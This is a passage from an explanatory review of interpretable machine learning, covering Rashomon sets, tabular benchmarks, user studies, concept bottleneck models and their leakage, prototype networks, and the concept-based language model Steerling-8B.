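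These conditions can fail. If the simple models all lie in one part of the large class, even a huge Rashomon set may contain none of them. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for the methods and data used in practice. The theorems also define a simple model as one from a smaller class, which does not guarantee that a person can read it. The theorems compare that model only with the best model in the large class, so if the large class contains only linear models, they don't show how well a neural network would perform.

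An analyst can still look for indirect signs of a large Rashomon set. One sign is that several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, though this can have other causes. Semenova and colleagues suggest running these algorithms before searching for an optimal points table or tree, which takes much more computation.

### Why noise favours simple models

Data about people often have large Rashomon sets, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this partly to noise in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends within two years of leaving prison, for example, depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Their argument has four steps:

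1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, the variance of its error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong in 23% of cases and the variance rises to about 0.18.
2. Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to performance on new cases, so a flexible model is more likely to fit accidents in the training data.
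3. Analysts notice this when they test models on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, this kind of testing favoured shallower decision trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is nearly optimal. The researchers confirmed this on 19 datasets, using trees of different depths and linear models with different numbers of inputs. The analyst therefore has a good chance of finding an even simpler model that performs well.

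In a separate test on 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees generally rose as the researchers added noise.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Their theory also gives less support to simple models on very large datasets. In the formula behind the second step, the gap between training and test error shrinks as the number of training cases grows, so a complex model with enough data may regain its advantage despite the noise.

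### Benchmarks on tabular data

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that researchers keep updating with new models. It measures error as 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, and uses other standard measures for outcomes with more than two classes and for quantities (regression). It then compares methods in pairs to calculate Elo ratings. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is rated 1,000 with default settings. Another measure, improvability, is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error.

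*TabAbax* (2026) published the October 2026 results for 99 methods on 51 datasets:

| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 34.6% | 1,027 | 397 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,220 | 21.2% | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| XGBoost | 1,336 | 18.1% | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| CatBoost | 1,389 | 16.9% | 1,391 | 1,497 |
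| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% | 1,845 | 2,144 |

XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many trees that can each combine several inputs. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many other tables, which takes a new task's training cases as part of its input. The table shows TabPFN-3.5 at its default settings and the other methods after tuning.

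The explainable boosting machine is less accurate on average than the boosted trees. Its rating implies that XGBoost would beat it on about 60% of classification datasets and 86% of regression datasets, although 13 regression datasets are too few for a precise estimate. The foundation model would beat it on about 98% of all datasets.

Elo ratings can make small differences look large. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that TabArena uses Elo because it gives every dataset equal influence, whatever the scale of the errors. A method that loses by a tiny margin on every dataset can therefore get a very low rating. Improvability shows the size of the gaps better. If an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.900 on some task and every method performed at its average improvability, XGBoost would reach about 0.904, TabPFN-3.5 about 0.915 and the best method about 0.921.

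On some medical data, interpretable models are almost as accurate as other models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that use survey answers to screen for cardiovascular disease. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. CatBoost scored 0.8439, and TabICL, a tabular foundation model, scored 0.8440. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

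The TabArena results don't include sparse trees, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared them with other readable models. On 137 regression datasets, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally performed best. On 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently ahead among those tested, which included optimal sparse trees. The trees' main drawback was long training time. The benchmark left out boosted trees and foundation models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy sparse trees lose relative to them.

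A single tree can beat an additive model when inputs interact. In *BAM* (Koike, 2026), a standard decision tree predicted bike rentals with an average error (RMSE) of 58.6, compared with 99.8 for an explainable boosting machine without pairwise terms. Adding pairwise terms cut the boosting machine's error to 49.4. But Koike argues that these terms are often too jagged for a person to understand, and proposes a model made of 15 smooth bumps, each drawn over at most two inputs. Its error was 66.0, so making the graphs easier to understand reduced accuracy somewhat. On a diabetes dataset, the same model's AUC was within 0.01 of the explainable boosting machine's.

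These results support Rudin's claim for some noisy medical predictions, but not for tabular data in general. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly concludes that additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Since the accuracy gap varies so much, a developer has to measure it on their own task before applying Rudin's rule against using a black box where a readable model performs equally well.

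### Images and text

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and none of them means much by itself. If someone photographing a dog moves the camera slightly, most of the numbers change, although the picture still shows the same dog. A points table for single pixels would be hard to interpret, like any formula with unnamed inputs, and would predict badly. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their effect still depends on the words around them. "Good" counts in a film's favour, unless the reviewer wrote "not good" or "good actors wasted on a bad script".

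*Interpretable Machine Learning* treats tabular and raw data as different problems, but maintains that interpretable models can match black boxes on images too. Its examples are deep networks with some readable parts, which still rely on a network to turn pixels into useful features. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence that a points table or a small tree could do as well on images.

### Experiments with users

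Even an accurate, readable model may not help people make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients. On typical apartments the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

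In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed much better than the other groups. But when they then gave their own estimates for ten typical apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Participants made their estimates worse by adjusting the model's predictions, which were more accurate on their own, but they still did better with any model than with none.

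The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The later experiments changed the conditions to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the mistake |
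|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the disadvantage. The guessing step in the first two experiments may also have contributed, because participants had just guessed the model's prediction and could have stayed close to that number. But the problem still appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so this can't be the whole explanation.

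The results may not apply to experts, who might recognise an unusual case more easily, or to other kinds of model, such as rule lists. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), a user study of post-hoc attributions, also found no evidence that simplicity, measured by the number of features in an explanation, affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models.

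The apartment experiments also did not test whether readable models help people find faults before anyone uses them. The researchers had themselves found a fault by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model put a high value on bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data also did so by inspecting a whole model, rather than judging one prediction at a time.

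## Can a deep network decide through named concepts or stored examples?

The points table for breast lesions needs a person to judge the shape and margin. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network for such judgments. The network scores a list of concepts chosen and named by people, and another model, usually much simpler, predicts the outcome from those scores. Prototype networks also end in a simple sum, but they add up how closely parts of an image resemble stored examples.

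### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the design as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ is the deep network that predicts the concepts, and $f$ predicts the outcome. The image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores $\hat{c}$. A developer can convert an ordinary network by giving one layer one neuron per concept and penalising the difference between each neuron's output and its concept label. The training images therefore need concept labels $c$ as well as outcomes $y$.

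Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts, so $f$ never sees $g$'s mistakes until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$, where $L_Y$ is the error on the outcome and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. A small $\lambda$ favours accurate outcomes over accurate concepts.

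They tested these models on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "has a red wing".

| Model | Knee X-rays, average error in grade (RMSE) | Birds, share of species wrong |
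|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network there. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

The bottleneck helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and changed the backgrounds for the test. Species classification error was 62.7% for the standard network and 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. Many species share a concept such as "red wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was less useful for predicting the concept than for predicting the species.

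### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray, they can replace that concept's score $\hat{c}_j$ with the correct value $c_j$, leave the other scores unchanged, and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded annotations. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

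Corrections work only if $f$ uses a concept score to mean what the user means by it. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, the independent model became the most accurate, because its $f$ had learned from true concept values. But when they trained a joint X-ray model with a small $\lambda$ of 0.01, correcting its concepts made the predictions slightly worse. The meaning of the scores had changed during training because that improved the grade predictions.

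The format of the scores can also make corrections harder. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so a user who knows that the wing is red must still decide what number to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that score in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections worked better in a joint model that passed probabilities to $f$, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used unbounded scores.

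### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept layer passes on information that the concepts' names do not describe. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with an extreme example. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the true concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But when the researchers trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the two concept probabilities, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

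The probabilities were useful because they were soft, meaning they could take any value between 0 and 1. A network might correctly decide that neither a 9 nor a 0 is a 4, but still give the 9 a slightly higher probability of being one. These small differences showed where each image lay in the data. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and an image's position along that direction alone could predict whether its digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

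Leakage occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained $g$ before introducing the odd-or-even task. It therefore does not require joint training, which researchers had previously blamed because it rewards $g$ for passing on anything that helps $f$. A user who saw that "is a 4" helped to predict odd digits could easily draw a false conclusion about 4s.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another test, the outcome was yes if at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Knowing the true values of those two concepts allows an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the outcome whenever the first two disagree. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores also carried information about the sign of the third number.

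*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. With real data, researchers can only estimate that predictor.

### Remedies for leakage

One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. This removes the small differences that made the digit experiment work. On one artificial dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy was 99.5% with unrounded ("soft") concepts and 48.6% with rounded ("hard") ones. However, rounding also discards real uncertainty, so a bone spur with a predicted probability of 51% counts the same as an obvious one.

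Rounding does not always stop leakage either. Eight yes-or-no concepts can form 256 patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

A side channel compensates for missing concepts by giving $f$ extra unnamed numbers $z$ straight from the image, so the prediction becomes $f(\hat{c}, z)$. This can restore accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction. The channel may also duplicate a named concept, so that correcting the concept's score changes the prediction little. Mahinpei and colleagues hoped an extra neuron would pick up the missing third number in their test, but it did not do so consistently.

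Concept embedding models replace each concept's single score with a vector. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", then mixes them according to the concept's probability. Correcting a concept replaces the mixture with the appropriate vector. Random corrections during training teach $f$ to respond to them. These models are often both accurate and easy to correct, but a vector can carry much more unnamed information than a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may therefore be less interpretable than the standard design.

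*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more each predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value does. In a single training run, leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

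### Whether leakage can be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 numbers identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and benefited more from corrections.

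The side-channel model needed an additional training penalty, which is the error that remains after a user corrects every concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y\big(f(c, z),\, y\big)\right]$$

This rewards $f$ for using correct concepts and leaves $z$ to supply the information they lack. Espinosa Zarlenga checked this by comparing the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the independent bottleneck. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

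This is good evidence that the side-channel model used its named concepts in much the same way as the other model. But it also used unnamed information, which users cannot inspect. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a bottleneck without leakage would offer the same partial explanation with much lower accuracy. This is convincing for a bird-watching app, but a partial explanation would not help a doctor who needs to know why a model's prediction went against the listed findings.

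Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The extra information must cover what the concepts leave out, and information about each concept must sit in the part that a correction changes. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, later proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions while corrections still make its predictions much worse.

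The danger is greatest when users correct only some of the concepts, as they normally would with a long list. Suppose a model wrongly detects a red wing and misses a hooked beak, and the two mistakes cancel out. If the user corrects only the wing, nothing offsets the mistake about the beak, and the prediction gets worse. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ does not reliably prevent this because it covers only the case where every concept is right. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the error. Using both penalties made harmful corrections less common and less damaging, with little effect on accuracy.

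### Concept scores without visible evidence

A concept can count as correct in the test data even when the image doesn't show it. In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A photograph that shows only a bird's head can therefore have a label for the colour of its legs.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-wide labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore match about 82% of the species-wide labels, but Koh and colleagues' models matched about 97%. A model can do this by recognising the species and then filling in its typical features, whereas the design is meant to identify the features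 first and use them to predict the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the concepts recorded for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy, while many concept bottleneck models report over 70%. Leakage does not explain all of the difference, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels can't capture shades of colour that a network might legitimately use. Still, the annotated concepts alone do not account for the reported accuracy. The researchers also showed that the predictions of concept embedding models can't be reconstructed from the displayed scores alone, because the missing information is in the vectors behind those scores.

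Many newer models avoid the cost of human labels by using a vision-language model, which is trained on images with text, to label the concepts, but this adds another source of error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that such models often predict the right outcome from poor concepts, and that accuracy on the outcome is a weak indicator of concept quality. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that the concepts these models learn can be substantially worse than those of bottlenecks trained on human labels.

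*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a simple leakage test that developers could adopt. The test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrain the model. If the model still predicts the outcome well, it must be using leaked information. In this test and a second one, a model with machine-labelled concepts leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

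### Prototype networks

Some visual features are hard to name, even for people who recognise them easily. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, presented ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored vectors tied to training images. It classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 vectors $z$ stands for one patch of the image.
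2. The model calculates the squared distance $d^2 = \|z - p_j\|^2$ between every patch vector and every prototype $p_j$.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The model keeps only the best-matching patch for each prototype.
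4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

The bird model has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it computed a similarity of 6.5 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.4 between its wing and a stored wing. A user can look at both pairs of patches and see how much each contributed to the prediction.

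At the start of training, the prototypes are just lists of numbers with no picture attached. Training pulls patches of a species towards that species' prototypes and pushes them away from the others. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \,\in\, \text{patches of species } k} \|z - p_j\|$$

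After this step, the prototype equals the vector the network computes for a real patch, so the software can display that patch. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. This makes the model rely less on arguments like "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

ProtoPNet lost little accuracy by using prototypes. Across six base networks, it scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above the same network without them. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave users three times as many prototypes to look at.

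### What counts as similar

The displayed patches are the ones the model compared, but it compared them as vectors. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether this kind of similarity matches what people see. They altered bird photographs too slightly for people to notice, aiming to move a match to a different part of the image. In one example, the network then matched a stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The attack could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

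The researchers also tested a problem that users are more likely to meet than a deliberate attack on an explanation. They saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, and the network learned to use the compression artefacts, which people can barely see. On uncompressed versions of the test photographs, its similarity scores fell sharply and its accuracy dropped from about 80% to 45%. Its explanations had shown matching heads and wings, without indicating that the file format mattered. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its images of one disease came from one scanner.

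Both problems can be partly fixed. Training on attacked images cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Adding random JPEG compression during training made the similarity scores more stable and restored accuracy on uncompressed photographs to about 76%.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, studied how people judge and use these explanations, with 950 participants across 19 studies. Participants found 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions convincing, but also 54% of its wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the correct species. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, participants picked the correct species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, compared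 with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, a post-hoc method, they were correct 71.2% of the time.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of a vague quality, which are unreliable, and hid the similarity scores that the model uses. The objection has some merit, since Kim and colleagues did simplify the explanations after the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. But people's difficulty with the full explanations is also a problem for the models, because those are the explanations that show how the models decide.

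Newer prototypes are easier to understand. *DisParQ* (2026) tested whether 120 people could find the part of an image that a prototype referred to. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ's prototypes and 60% with those of PIP-Net, an earlier model. Even when people recognise the part, the model may be responding to something else in it, as with the JPEG artefacts.

A picture of two matching heads also does not show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after training. *This looks like what?* (2025) discusses having a vision-language model describe the match in words, but warns that the description may not be faithful to the prototype network's decision. In both cases, a model meant to be interpretable by construction still needs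 a post-hoc explanation.

### Networks that act as a weighted sum

Two other designs avoid named concepts and stored examples, and make the whole network act as a linear model whose weights change with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks in 2018. These have the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where one network learns the features $h_i$ and another computes their weights $\theta_i$. Training encourages the weights to change slowly, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. The features have no names in advance, and they may not match the ones experts use. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the radiologists' ten concepts from such a network, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for their bottleneck models.

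B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, apply the idea directly to pixels. An ordinary neuron computes $w \cdot x$. A B-cos neuron uses a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length one and multiplies the result by a measure of how well it lines up with the input:

$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 2$, an angle of 60 degrees between the two vectors halves the neuron's output. Training has to align the weights with patterns in the images to get a strong output. For each image, the layers combine into a single matrix, so the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. The weights for the predicted class often resemble the object when plotted as a picture.

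This sum is exact, but it can still be hard to read. Even a small colour photograph needs more than 150,000 weights for each class, and a different photograph has different weights. The weights also do not show what would happen if a pixel changed, because the change would alter the weights.

The same function can have several exact sums. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, so the output is 6. Treating $x_2$ as the weight on $x_1$ credits all 6 to $x_1$, treating $x_1$ as the weight on $x_2$ credits all 6 to $x_2$, and splitting the product evenly credits 3 to each. All three sums equal 6, but setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. A network's design selects one of these sums, and the fact that it is exact doesn't make it the right description of which inputs matter.

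### Limiting what the network can see

In all these designs, a person can usually read the last step, but the network that computes the concepts, similarities or weights is as opaque as any other. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) draws concept bottlenecks, prototype networks and neural additive models in a single notation, which it also applies to a language model with a concept layer. The designs differ in what comes before the sum. Each small network in a neural additive model takes one named input, so a graph can show everything it does, whereas a network that computes "red wing" takes the whole photograph, and its responses to every possible image can't be graphed.

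Some researchers therefore restrict how much of the image this network can use for each patch. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that the patch vectors in ProtoPNet can depend on the entire image, because each convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring areas. A box around the bird's head is misleading because the match may use information from outside the box. Their design limits how far information can spread across the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) processes each part of the image in isolation, so nothing outside that part can affect the match.

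Saralajew and colleagues tried the same approach with concept bottlenecks. When they limited the network to small patches, a classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the human annotations. Most of the extra information in the scores had therefore come from outside the small patches. Even with this limit, a model trained on species-wide labels often used patches of the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail.

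## Can a language model be built to be interpretable?

A concept bottleneck for bird photographs uses 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens and has to write about any subject, so its concept list would need to cover most of what people write about. Gao and colleagues sort the attempts to build readable language models into five families:

| Family | What the designer builds in | Example |
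|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Calculations whose mathematical form people can inspect | B-cos language models |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables that stand for human concepts | Concept bottlenecks |
| Representational decomposability | Separate vectors for separate meanings | Backpack models |
| Explicit modularisation | Separate modules, and a router that picks among them | Mixture-of-experts models |
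| Latent sparsity | Few active connections or neurons | Weight-sparse transformers |

The families overlap, and researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Some designs are harder to interpret than their structure suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The router's choices can be recorded, but standard training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, so an expert may have no speciality that a person could name.

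### How Steerling-8B chooses a token

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8.4 billion parameters, many more than earlier concept bottleneck language models. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

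Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, it sees texts in which a marker hides some of the tokens, and it learns to restore them. To write, it starts with a block of 64 markers and replaces them with tokens, beginning with the position where it is most confident. It chooses each token in five steps:

1. The model's 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state $h$ for the position, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
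2. A small network gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model develops during training and which start without names. The model keeps the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.
3. Every concept has a learned vector. The model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results, giving $\hat{k}$ for the named concepts and $\hat{u}$ for the discovered ones.
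4. Whatever the concepts fail to capture becomes the residual part, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. (This is separate from the residual stream.)
5. The output layer holds a vector $W_y$ for every possible token $y$, and uses it to calculate that token's score, or logit:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is completing "The citizens cast their ..." and its strongest named concept is "state elections", with an activation of 0.9. If that concept's vector has a dot product of 3 with the output vector for "ballots", the concept adds 2.7 to the logit for "ballots". If the other named concepts add 1.3, the discovered concepts 2.5 and the residual 0.8, the logit is 7.3. Setting "state elections" to zero and changing nothing else lowers it to exactly 4.6.

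The three parts always add up to $h$ because the residual is whatever the other two leave over, so the output layer receives the same vector it would receive without any concept module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the direct path from the hidden state to the output as removed, but this is true only of a version without the residual. Barbiero, who drew the architecture as a diagram, also classifies Steerling as a residual model. We learn little about the model from the exact sum alone, because anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state in the same way using arbitrary vectors, and the sum would still be exact. If Steerling's split is more informative, that must be because of how the model was trained.

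### Where the concepts come from

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs built one with a system it calls Atlas. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages, about 500 million tags in total. Atlas grouped similar tags, discarded poor groups and named the rest. The concepts range from broad to narrow subjects and include tones of voice. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

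In a pilot, Guide Labs showed people words typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72. The pilot shows that the names generally describe the labelled text well, but it doesn't establish what Steerling's internal activations represent.

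The model was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and then on another 150 billion that included more mathematics and code. It learned to restore masked tokens, match the concept labels, capture the rest of the hidden state with discovered concepts, and keep the labeled and discovered concepts independent. Early in training, the output layer received the correct concept labels instead of the model's predictions, to limit leakage. Training also randomly dropped the residual part, which discouraged the model from relying on it.

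Because the list of concepts is fixed, two training runs of Steerling would at least use the same named concepts, although they could give them different weights. Methods that explain a finished model may lack this advantage. One common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into a small number of active features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features.

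### Performance and cost

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
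| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so Steerling's score is respectable for the compute it used. But the gap widened after training to follow instructions. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA, also a diffusion model, and 55.4% for LLaMA3. All the comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

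The benchmark gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, Guide Labs hid too many tokens late in the first stage of training, and Steerling's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before recovering in the second stage.

To isolate the effect of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss $L^*$ achievable with each amount of compute $C$:

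$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

For left-to-right models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. The researchers conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

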